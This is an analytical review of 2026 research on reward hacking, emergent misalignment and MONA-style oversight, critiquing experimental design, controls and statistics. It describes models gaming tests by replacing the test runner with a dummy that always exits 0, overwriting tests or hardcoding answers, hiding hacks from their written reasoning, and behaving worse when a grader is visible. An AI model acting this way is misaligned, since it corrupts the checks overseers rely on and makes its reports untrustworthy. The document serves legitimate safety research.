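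The prompts meant to prevent misalignment produced the highest rates of framing colleagues and disrupting monitoring. The experiment was a weak test of Anthropic's finding, which these results seem to contradict. All six runs used a KL penalty of β = 0.02, and later sweeps suggested that misalignment is more common without a penalty. When few models misbehave, a preventive prompt has little to reduce, and noise can easily give the runs with such prompts the highest rates. There was also only one run per prompt. In reply to a reader's question, one of the researchers agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

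A better order would be to find a value of β at which the untreated model is reliably misaligned, confirm this on several seeds, and only then compare prompts. The untreated runs would act as a positive control. If they showed no misalignment, the researcher could stop before running five more settings to test the remedy.

The evidence that β affects misalignment is limited. Golechha and colleagues ran a further sweep on Olmo 32B that combined different styles of hint with β = 0, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1. Lower β led to faster and more consistent hacking. The two highest misalignment averages, 8.6% and 4.9%, were at β = 0, but the third highest, 4.4%, was at 0.1, the largest penalty in the sweep. With the same style of hint, raising β from 0 to 0.1 cut the average from 8.6% to 4.4%. For Olmo 7B in the main sweep, the averages at 0 and 0.02 were almost equal. These figures are consistent with β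 having a moderate effect in the larger model, but the three highest results of a large grid are likely to include runs that scored high by chance.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Golechha and colleagues tested misalignment at every checkpoint of one document-route run. For all the others, they chose a checkpoint by hand, right after hacking had peaked. Selecting on the hacking rate is safer than selecting on misalignment, because the highest of several noisy misalignment measurements tends to overstate the true rate. If ten checkpoints all had a true Frame Colleague rate of 18%, and each test used 100 answers, the highest measured rate would average about 24%.

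Even so, a baseline with closed loopholes has no hacking peak, so the rule gives no checkpoint for it. The rule also confounds β with training length. In the hint sweep, models with a lower β learned to hack sooner, so their checkpoints would tend to come from earlier steps. If misalignment follows hacking with a delay, the rule will also underestimate it, because it takes checkpoints just after the peak.

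In some long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. One Olmo 32B run in the prompted sweep learned to hack and then lost the behaviour. The researchers have no explanation. If they had chosen a stopping step in advance and it fell in such a dip, they would have recorded a model that didn't hack and might have attributed that to the KL penalty.

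A written rule for choosing checkpoints would avoid most of these problems. For example, the researcher could test every run at the same five steps and at the first checkpoint where the hacking rate has stayed above 80% for three measurements in a row. Each baseline would be tested at the same steps as its paired hacking run. Runs that never reach 80% would stay in the results, marked as such. Plotting the hacking rate throughout training, as Golechha and colleagues did, lets readers see whether the chosen step was typical.

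### What the judge counts as misaligned

MacDiarmid and colleagues used language models to judge the answers in their tests, and Golechha and colleagues found that this grading worked better for Claude than for smaller open models. In Monitor Disruption, the judge mistook garbled reasoning for strategic planning. In another test, an answer with helpful safety advice scored 17 out of 100, below the misalignment threshold of 20, because it mentioned firearms. Philosophical discussions of autonomy counted as misaligned even when the model rejected self-preservation.

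The researchers removed two tests. One asked about the model's goals, and its judge marked evasive replies such as "I do not have goals" as misaligned. The other offered the model a chance to copy itself elsewhere, but the offer was in a simple cipher. Most of the open models could not read it, so their score of 0% was not evidence of good behaviour.

For the remaining four tests, they used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade answers with a single strict rule, which counts an answer as misaligned only if it shows clear ill intent, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. Confused, evasive and academic answers count as aligned.

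A short calculation shows when judge errors matter. Let t be the true share of misaligned answers, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

m = st + f(1 − t).

If the judge flags the same share s of misaligned answers and the same share f of harmless answers for two models, the difference between their measured rates is (s − f) times the true difference. Such errors shrink a real difference but can't create one. For example, a judge that catches only 60% of misaligned answers and never flags a harmless one would turn a true difference of 10 percentage points into a measured difference of 6.

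The more serious problem is a judge whose errors depend on the setting. Suppose 2% of answers are misaligned both before and after training, and the judge catches all of them. If it also flags 1% of harmless answers before training and 6% afterwards, because the trained model writes more gibberish, the measured rate rises from about 3% to 8%. That is about as large as many of the averages in this study. A sweep over β is especially prone to this error, because a model trained without a penalty can drift further from normal language. Golechha and colleagues tracked gibberish in some runs, and it makes sense to track it at every setting.

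The best check is to have people label a sample of answers from each setting, including answers that the judge did not flag. If the answers are saved, a researcher can also easily rescore them with a different judge and compare the two sets of scores to see how much of the gap between the Institute's results and Anthropic's comes from the grading. The Institute's team published such a comparison for its baseline Olmo 32B model and released transcripts of its tests.

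Grading is only one of the differences that might explain the gap. Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models might generalise more, that three simple hacks are easy to memorise, and that open models may associate hacking less strongly with wrongdoing or have a weaker sense of being a particular character. Each explanation would need to be tested separately with everything else held fixed, for example by sweeping over the number of different hacks.

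### Hacks that the reasoning leaves out

Most unexpectedly, in some runs a model worked through a genuine solution in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer), then gave an answer that contained a hack. Golechha and colleagues compared runs without the KL penalty (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.02) for Olmo 32B and Olmo 7B. In both models, this mismatch was more common with the penalty. The two Olmo 7B runs had similar hacking rates, so a difference in hacking rate doesn't explain the result for that model.

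The team treats the link with β as a hypothesis because it rests on two comparisons without repeated seeds. They also suggest that a hack the model doesn't reason about may be closer to a memorised trick, which would explain why they saw less misalignment with a penalty. In June 2026 they published a follow-up on how KL penalties affect reasoning.

One possible mechanism is that the KL penalty adds up over every token, while the reward depends only on whether the tests pass. Suppose a hack adds 10 to the KL divergence, and reasoning openly about it adds another 50. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 1.2 for the open version and 0.2 for the silent one, so the silent hack has the higher total reward. At β = 0, their totals are equal. However, the reference model is less likely to produce a hack after reasoning toward an honest solution than after reasoning that announces the hack, which would increase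 the silent hack's penalty. Logging the KL divergence separately for the reasoning and the answer would show which effect is larger.

A reader tested one of the released checkpoints with all its reasoning removed and found that it still hacked in 20 out of 20 attempts. It carried out the hack correctly but failed badly at solving the actual problem. The hack therefore didn't depend on the written reasoning, at least in that checkpoint. Removing the reasoning is a more direct test than reading it, and Mendi and Bent used a similar test for decisions about when to speak.

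The automatic word search can't detect this pattern reliably. It counts cases where the model considers a hack but rejects it, and it doesn't show whether an answer contains a hack when the reasoning has no suspicious words. Golechha and colleagues used language models to judge the reasoning in their most important runs, but not in all of them because this slowed training. The record for each setting should include at least a count of all four combinations.

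| | Reasoning mentions the hack | Reasoning does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contains the hack | Open hack | Silent hack |
| Answer does not contain it | Hack considered and rejected | Ordinary attempt |

This also matters for the misalignment scores, since some of the tests examine the model's reasoning. If a higher β makes models leave their intentions out of their reasoning, measured misalignment could fall without any change in behaviour. The researchers list this as a limitation.

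Google accidentally produced a clearer case of the same problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model.

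If the features of the solutions are a fair count of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, and open ones fell from about 89 to 80. A researcher who tracked only the words would have reported that the penalty cut hacking by more than half. The word count fell much more than the number of open hacks, perhaps because it also includes repeated mentions and hacks the model considered and rejected.

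Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Elsewhere in the report, in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Google says it avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal so that the reasoning stays useful for detecting misbehaviour. A KL penalty involves no monitor, so if the Institute's hypothesis is right, that precaution alone would not prevent silent hacks.

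## A null result with working controls: reward hacking without wider misalignment

The GPT-OSS models never learned to hack in the Institute's document route. Yudelson and Ivanov trained the larger one, GPT-OSS 120b, and another open model, Kimi K2.5, until both hacked regularly, but found almost no misalignment beyond the hacking. Their controls rule out several, but not all, of the usual reasons for a null result.

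### Hacks the models found for themselves

Yudelson and Ivanov trained their models in a varied set of programming environments with exploitable rewards. They used a curriculum (a planned order of tasks) to encourage exploration, and they used no KL penalty. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues and the Institute's team, they did not tell their models about the loopholes, either in prompts or in documents.

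The researchers designed some environments so that no single trick would always work. In one, each problem ran its tests differently, and the tests shared only a command that should exit with code 0 if the program was correct. Both models still found a trick that always worked. GPT-OSS, for example, replaced the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always exits with code 0. More often, it overwrote the tests or printed the expected answers, usually after writing something like "let's cheat". Kimi mostly typed the expected answers into its code, and they never saw it announce that it was cheating.

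The trained models also hacked more on tasks they had not seen in training, including ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems in which one test is wrong, so an honest solution can't pass. However, the hacking did not carry over to every task. In a maze task, the model could have searched the file system for the reward function and exploited it. It usually didn't search, but on the few occasions when it did, it exploited the function successfully.

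### What each control rules out

Yudelson and Ivanov gave both models the six misalignment tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues before and after training. Scores were near zero throughout, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor disruption test. They also asked the standard questions from Betley and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned. About 1% of the answers were misaligned.

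The rise in hacking is the manipulation check, which shows that the null result isn't due to models never learning to hack. Other studies have failed this check. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning runs that never reached high hacking rates, after which the team switched to fine-tuning. Many of the hacks it counted were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed, so it helps to read a sample of supposed hacks before trusting the rate. OpenAI also found no broad misalignment in a model during reinforcement learning, but successful hacks remained rare in that run, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of frequent hacking.

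As a positive control, Yudelson and Ivanov repeated the experiment by Betley and colleagues on Kimi and GPT-OSS. Supervised fine-tuning made both models misaligned. This shows that both models can become broadly misaligned and that at least some of the tests can detect it. The control supports only the tests on which the fine-tuned models scored as misaligned, so each of the six behavioural tests needs the same check.

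The untrained Kimi sometimes failed the monitor disruption test too, so without the untrained models as a baseline, Kimi's failures after training would have looked like an effect of hacking. A model trained with the loopholes closed, like the Institute's, would be a closer match. If the extra training made Kimi safer in general while hacking made it worse, the two effects could have cancelled out on this test. This is less of a concern for the other tests, where scores started near zero and had no room to fall.

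Finally, to try to provoke misalignment, Yudelson and Ivanov took a model that already hacked and trained it for about 50 more steps with a prompt that called hacking unsafe and completely unacceptable. Without such a prompt, a model may treat hacking as acceptable, and Betley and colleagues had found that a harmless reason for writing insecure code, such as a security class, prevented wider misalignment. The prompt briefly reduced reward and hacking, but both soon recovered, and misalignment scores hardly changed.

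This is evidence that the missing prohibition doesn't explain the null result. But the models never mentioned the prompt in their reasoning, and they may have learned to ignore it. A better test would include the prohibition from the first step, before hacking became a habit, and check that the model still followed other instructions in the same prompt.

### What a score of zero can hide

The fine-tuned models show that the tests can detect misalignment caused by imitating insecure code, but misalignment caused by reinforcement learning might appear in different situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on flawed environments that encouraged hacking. The model behaved like ordinary Claude on harmful requests, but could be led to comply when a prompt said it would be graded and the grader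 was clearly visible. If Kimi and GPT-OSS changed in the same way, tests with no visible grader would miss the change.

This would be fairly easy to check because Yudelson and Ivanov released their trained models and some intermediate checkpoints. Someone could run each misalignment test with and without a visible grader, on both the trained and untrained models. A commenter similarly suggested testing for misalignment with the training prompts. Repeating the training is harder because the environments are available only on request. The researchers worried that AI companies might train on them by accident.

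A positive control based on reinforcement learning would also help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness improved a model's results on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Reinforcement learning can therefore change results on broad tests of behaviour, at least for the better and in that model. A similar control for Kimi and GPT-OSS would directly reward one narrow kind of harmful behaviour and check whether scores on the six tests change. If they did not, the zeros after reward hacking would be much weaker evidence that hacking does not cause wider misalignment.

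The number of training runs also limits the conclusion. Yudelson and Ivanov say they may have tried too few seeds and settings. Even if five training runs showed no misalignment, the true rate of misaligned runs could still be as high as 45% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound). Yudelson and Ivanov also think their result may be consistent with the Institute's uneven results.

Kimi is the weaker case because it hacked less to begin with, was harder to tune, and never discovered a hack in SWE-Fixer, one of the training environments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behaviour will become from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. In its model, a constant advantage raises the log-odds of the behaviour at a constant rate. A hack that starts in one answer out of 1,000 has log-odds of −6.9, and one that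 starts in one out of ten has log-odds of −2.2, so the rarer hack takes about three times as long to reach 50%. Saving the starting rate and reward advantage for each type of hack would show whether Kimi needed more training or had little to gain from hacking.

Near the end of its run, GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens in a small fraction of attempts. The researchers discarded that part of the run but warn that the cause may have affected earlier checkpoints. A plot of the share of garbled answers at each checkpoint would show when the problem started.

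### Five explanations for the missing misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov discuss five possible reasons why they found less misalignment than earlier studies. The last column suggests an experiment for each.

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against | Run that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| These models don't become misaligned through reinforcement learning | Claude did so much more consistently | Both did so through fine-tuning, and the Institute saw some misalignment in GPT-OSS | Train Olmo 7B in the same environments |
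| The hacks were too varied | Studies with a few easily memorised hacks found more misalignment | Anthropic's environments were probably at least as varied | Compare three hacks with the full set at equal hacking rates |
| The tasks were almost all software | The models hacked much more on software tasks | Earlier studies found misalignment after software training alone | Replace half the tasks with other kinds |
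| Training was too short or badly tuned | Kimi was hard to train | GPT-OSS trained for a long time and hacked reliably | Train longer, with several seeds |
| The models needed documents about hacking first | Both earlier studies used them | Both also found misalignment in a prompted route without documents | Train with and without the documents |

The researchers are inconsistent about the role of model choice, calling it a large factor in their main discussion but probably not the main explanation in an appendix. Their positive control can't settle how much it matters. As one exchange in the comments suggests, fine-tuning makes a model imitate text it did not write, while reinforcement learning strengthens its own answers. The effect of reinforcement learning may therefore depend more on how consistent the model's character was at the start.

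The missing KL penalty is a poor explanation for the null result. In the Institute's study, the most misaligned runs mostly had no penalty, so leaving it out should, if anything, have made misalignment more likely.

The use of documents could explain why misalignment appeared at Anthropic and the Institute but not here. It can't explain why misalignment was stronger at Anthropic than at the Institute, since both used documents. Prompts that describe the hacks might have the same effect as documents, by leading the model to treat hacking as a single kind of bad behaviour. A fair test would compare three groups, given documents, descriptive prompts or neither. Each group would need its own baseline, measured just before reinforcement learning, as in the Institute's study.

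Data saved during training could narrow the options further. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. It divides the change in the average level of a trait into two parts:

change in trait = selection + transmission.

Selection is positive when answers with the trait tend to earn more reward. Transmission covers changes in the trait that selection doesn't explain, such as when training on one kind of answer alters another. The paper tracked three internal features of a model during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward helped predict whether it would rise or fall, but not by how much.

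For a model that learns to hack, researchers could have a judge score a sample of training answers for hostility and attempts to avoid oversight, then record how each score correlates with reward. A correlation near zero would mean that training did not select for these traits directly, so only generalisation from hacking could have increased them. If the correlation was clearly positive but the misalignment tests still showed nothing, researchers would have reason to re-examine the tests.

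### Does varied training make things better or worse?

Yudelson and Ivanov expected varied hacks to generalise more widely, because a model that can't rely on one memorised trick has to reason about how to exploit each task. After seeing their results, they suggested that varied hacks may lead to less misalignment than a single hack, because a model with many separate hacks may learn a toolkit, while a model with one may come to see itself as a cheater. They acknowledge that this explanation is somewhat post hoc.

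Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can become dominant if training is varied enough.

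A simplified calculation shows the logic. Suppose training has T updates spread evenly over K environments, and each environment has its own hack. A hack that works in one environment is useful in only T/K updates, while working out what the grader rewards is useful in all T. If each useful update adds c to the logarithm of a strategy's weight, the general strategy gains on any one hack by

cT − cT/K = cT(1 − 1/K).

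With one environment, the general strategy gains nothing. Suppose it starts out 1,000 times rarer than each hack, so it has to make up a gap of log 1,000, or 6.9. If cT is 10, it gains 6.7 with three environments and 7.5 with four, so it needs at least four to close the gap.

The universal hack, replacing the program that runs the tests, works across many problems, so by this calculation it has the same advantage as the general strategy, but it doesn't require the model to think about reward. Variety in the training environments favours reward-seeking only if no simple trick works in all of them. Counting the different hacks that succeed in each environment would therefore describe the variety of training better than counting the environments.

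The prediction by van der Weij and colleagues is compatible with the toolkit explanation, because a model can seek reward without being malicious. Varied training could produce a model that seeks reward everywhere but doesn't try to frame a colleague. Yudelson and Ivanov's models sought reward more often after training, mostly in tasks that resembled the training set or where the scoring was obvious. This seems to fit the toolkit explanation better than a general drive to seek reward, but nearly all the environments involved software, so the training may not have been varied enough to test the prediction.

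A sweep over 1, 4, 16 and 64 environments, with the total number of updates fixed, would test both ideas if it measured reward-seeking and misalignment separately. For reward-seeking, researchers could use the method of Højmark and colleagues, who changed what models believed about their grader. Changing what a model believes the grader rewards should change the behaviour of a reward-seeking model but have little effect on one with only a toolkit. Researchers would also need to log the hacking rate, because each environment gets fewer updates as the number of environments grows, and a model that has not yet learned the hacks would look harmless.

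### Failures that nobody published

In a comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post, one reader said that several people had privately tried to cause emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to teach models to hack, some of them before Anthropic's paper, and that nobody published these attempts because they failed. The reader gave no names, numbers or descriptions of the experiments. The comment makes Yudelson and Ivanov's result somewhat less surprising, but some of the attempts may have failed because the models never hacked much, as happened in EleutherAI's.

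Selective publication can distort the record even if every published result is correct. Suppose that 20% of attempts produce misalignment, and that researchers publish 90% of those attempts but only 10% of the rest. Out of 100 attempts, they would publish 18 that produced misalignment and eight that did not. Misalignment would then appear in 69% of published studies, and a reader could conclude that it is the normal outcome.

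Published effects also tend to be too large, for the same reason that the best setting in a sweep looks better than it is. The bias can also change over time. Once a positive result is famous, a failure to reproduce it becomes interesting enough to publish, which may be why two such reports about Anthropic's result now exist.

### What preregistration adds

Preregistration means writing down the design and analysis of an experiment before running it. A public plan lets other people see that the experiment took place even if the result is null. Preregistration also prevents the researcher from choosing the most favourable outcome, checkpoint or comparison afterwards.

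*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy cheating from one another. The agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench and could see code their teammates had submitted. Each protocol specified the sample size, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and a range of predicted results for each hypothesis. Vaid chose the sample sizes by simulating each experiment's statistical power, and recorded later changes with a date and a reason.

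Several results were null. When an honest agent left a note in the shared record explaining why it had given up on the task, 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. If we treat the agents as independent, the difference is compatible with anything from a reduction of about ten percentage points to a small increase. In a separate experiment, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Without the null result for the note, readers might have assumed that any objection from an honest agent would help. Vaid also notes that a comparison between two ways of connecting the agents in a network had little power to detect a difference.

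The protocols are in the project's own repository, which Vaid plans to release when the article is published. Until then, outsiders can't check the dates or whether any registered experiment is missing. A public registry that records the date independently would solve this.

Vaid's agents were existing models with fixed weights, so running another 84 took little compute. Preregistration is also possible when training takes a lot of compute. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) registered the design, the checkpoints and a rule for interpreting the results before starting two reinforcement learning runs. Both runs used the same seed, and the paper labeled them exploratory in the registration, so readers can tell that the results need confirmation.

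A registration for a study like Yudelson and Ivanov's could require a hacking rate of at least 50% before a run counts as a test of the hypothesis. It could also fix the number of seeds, the checkpoints to test and the margin for an equivalence test, such as two percentage points on each misalignment test. A useful rule for garbled output could be discarding the part of a run after the last checkpoint where fewer than 1% of answers contain random tokens, and reporting the misalignment scores with and without that part.

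## A zero produced by too little training: the Camera Dropbox extension

Yudelson and Ivanov could show that their models had learned to hack before they scored near zero on the misalignment tests. A zero means much less when an agent has hardly learned anything. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a learned-approval agent never hacked its reward but completed its task in only 11.9% of episodes. The experiment extends MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a training method from Google DeepMind.

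### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed the method to prevent reward hacks that take several steps, where the early steps earn nothing unless the later ones follow. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. In state s, the agent learns to pick the action a that maximises

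r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

A myopic agent ignores the later rewards, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to zero. It has no incentive to set up a hack that pays off later, but it also has no incentive to do useful groundwork. MONA therefore adds an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and the agent maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The agent can still work towards distant goals, but training rewards only the steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

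The overseer has to judge the action without seeing its results. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided whether to accept them, using data in which the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer. When they based the overseer's approval on the decision a frozen model made from each summary, the model in training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and hacking returned.

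The horizon h is the number of steps over which the agent adds up its rewards. Heath writes the objective as

J(π) = E[A(t) + γA(t+1) + … + γ^(h−1) A(t+h−1)],

where A(t) is the approval for the action at step t. MONA uses h = 1, and a larger h brings training closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, so h is a safety parameter that researchers can sweep. In their own sweep, Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When they added noise to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed the task, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. A sweep over h needs more than two values, because its effect can change direction. In an example they constructed, raising the horizon from one step to two cuts the return from 91 to −91.

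### Two boxes and a camera

Camera Dropbox, the environment for that sweep, is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent's task is to push one box into the hole. A camera points along the bottom row, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

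The agent can earn more by using one box to block the camera, pushing the other into the hole unseen, and then pushing in the first. If the intended solution takes 10 steps and the hack takes 20, their returns are 0.9 and 1.8. Farquhar and colleagues also calculate a true return, which the agent never sees and which counts the second box as −1 instead of +1. The intended solution's true return is 0.9 and the hack's is −0.2.

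An agent that never gets a box into the hole scores −0.5 and never hacks, like the robot that stands still in the hand-worked sweep. The hack takes more skill than the task because the agent has to move two boxes instead of one.

### Two different zeros

Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval exactly, from a policy that solves the task as intended. To find out what happens when the overseer is a learned model that makes mistakes, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict hacking. The approval was the difference between their probabilities.

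The sweep varied the approval method, the horizon (1, 4 or unlimited), the number of examples for the classifiers (512 or 2,048) and the training budget (768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps). It also varied calibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match how often its predictions come true. The best run with learned approval used a horizon of 1, 512 examples and 1,536 steps.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
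|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the figures | Released data | Released data | Heath's own run |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |
| Hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Failure | 0.7% | 0.1% | About 88% |

Heath gives no failure rate for the last run, but the three outcomes cover every episode, so it must be about 88%.

With exact approval, the agent pushed one box into the hole in almost every episode and left the other alone. With learned approval, it rarely got a box in. If a second box were as hard for it as the first, it would get both in during only about 1.4% of episodes (0.119²). The true figure would be lower, because the camera usually ends the episode after the first box. An agent with nothing to stop it from hacking could therefore easily score zero too.

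The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, which is about 30 episodes at 50 steps each, while the rules allow about 80 starting positions. Its average true return of −0.363 also suggests that it had little skill. If Heath kept the original rewards and every failed episode ran to the limit, the successful episodes must have averaged a return of about 0.65 and taken about 35 steps, whereas a direct solution takes roughly a dozen at most.

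Even 11.9% may flatter the method, since it comes from the best run in a sweep that mostly used one seed per setting.

### Checking released data and training again

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from result files that Farquhar and colleagues published. Heath confirmed that the files show the contrast described in the original paper, but says this was not a full retraining. Checking the files could not reveal a bug in the original training code or an unusual set of seeds, because either would have affected the files too.

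Heath reran the part of the original code that solves the grid by direct calculation, without a neural network. But for the neural-network agents, Heath wrote a modified version of the training program with a different network, four copies of the environment running in parallel, and rescaled rewards. The learned-approval run therefore differs from the exact-approval run in its approval, budget and code, so the two are even harder to compare than the Institute's hacking runs and their baselines.

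Heath lists the main limitations. The training budgets are orders of magnitude smaller than the original's, and longer training might lead to either better performance or hacking. The lack of hacking may be partly due to agents failing at everything. Most settings ran only once, although results can vary even with a fixed seed, and the sweep covers only one kind of environment.

Despite these caveats, the released data support the original contrast, researchers can use the new code to swap one approval method for another, and no learned-approval setting led to frequent hacking within 3,072 steps. But the results do not support two of Heath's broader conclusions. The first is that learned approval can preserve safety, at least in the weak sense of preventing observed hacking. With so little training, there may have been no hacking to prevent. The second is that MONA gets substantially worse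 when the overseer is a learned model. The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% could come entirely from training for one 650th as long.

### What a count of zero can rule out

Suppose an agent hacks with probability p in each of n independent episodes. The probability of seeing no hacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

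(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, assuming the trials are roughly independent.

Episodes from one training run share a policy, so n has to be the number of runs for estimating the share of runs that hack, as with confidence intervals. If half of all runs end with a policy that always hacks and half with one that never does, a researcher who trains once and tests 1,000 episodes has an even chance of seeing no hacks. The approximation 3/n is poor when n is small, so the exact formula is better. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) recommends it for small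 medical trials.

| Number of runs, none of which hacks | Highest share of runs that could hack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

The top row covers a setting that Heath ran once. Farquhar and colleagues averaged ten runs, so from the count alone, up to 26% of MONA runs could still hack. But a policy they calculated directly didn't hack either. And when they started training from a policy that always hacked, MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour. That agent could already hack, so lack of skill can't explain the result.

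The possible hacking rate also depends on which episodes are counted. Heath's agent could hack only in episodes where it got a box into the hole, which would be about 12 out of 100 test episodes. Zero hacks in those 12 episodes is compatible with a hacking rate of up to 22%, compared with up to 3% if all 100 are counted.

None of these limits apply to agents that train for longer. Running more seeds at 1,536 steps would only show more precisely how barely trained agents behave. Medical reviewers face a similar problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

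### Controls with the same budget

A clean result is evidence of safety only if an unsafe method would probably have given a different one. Kaur puts this into a formula. Let q₁ be the probability that a test finds harm if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the probability if it is safe. A clean result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose that by this point in training, an unsafe method would hack in 90% of runs and a safe one in none. A single clean run then cuts the odds that the method is unsafe to a tenth of what they were. If even an unsafe method would not have started hacking yet, q₁ is zero, the factor is 1, and a clean run is no evidence either way.

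The most direct way to estimate q₁ is to run ordinary training with the same budget and code. Heath lists ordinary training as one of the methods in the sweep but reports no result for it at these budgets. Exact approval and an untrained network would also be useful comparisons.

| Comparison with the 1,536-step run | Possible result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 1,536 steps | Almost no hacking | The budget is too small to test safety |
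| Ordinary training, 1,536 steps | Frequent hacking | The short horizon or the learned approval probably prevented it |
| Exact approval, 1,536 steps | About 12% intended behaviour | The budget explains the poor performance |
| Exact approval, 1,536 steps | Nearly 100% intended behaviour | The learned approval explains it |
| Untrained network | About 12% intended behaviour | The agent learned almost nothing |

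If the budget turns out to be too small, the next step is to extend training in at least one setting past the point where the agent reliably completes the task, because hacking can appear after competence does. In a programming task in the MONA study, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, its code had improved by steps 300 to 400, but strong hacking appeared only after about step 500, when the model began repeating one trivial test ten times. A run stopped at step 400 would have shown better programming and no obvious hacking.

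There is also reason to expect late hacking in Heath's set-up, because a hack that the classifiers mistake for intended behaviour would earn approval, and longer training gives the agent more chances to find one.

How much longer to train depends on when ordinary training starts to produce hacking, which varies even between repeats of the same recipe. The hacking rate before training is a poor guide, because Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher starting rate could start hacking later. It is therefore sensible to run ordinary training several times, then train with the safer method for well over the time the slowest of those runs took to start hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used 200 or 400 training steps, depending on the environment, so that any hacking would have time to develop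 fully.

Hacking, intended behaviour and failure belong on the same plot, measured throughout training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares four ways to reduce hacking in a language model. All four kept hacking below 20%, but only two preserved performance on the real task. With inoculation prompting, real performance dropped early in training and then partly recovered, so the apparent loss in performance depends on when the researcher measures it.

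Camera Dropbox is small enough to solve with value iteration, which avoids the question of training length. Value iteration, which Heath reran, directly calculates the best policy for a given reward and horizon by working backwards from the last step. Running it with the learned approval in place of the exact one would show what the classifiers reward. If the resulting policy hacks, Heath's agents may have stopped training before they found the hack. If it pushes in one box and stops, a longer training run should improve performance without hacking. If it does neither, the problem lies in the classifiers, and more training is unlikely to help.
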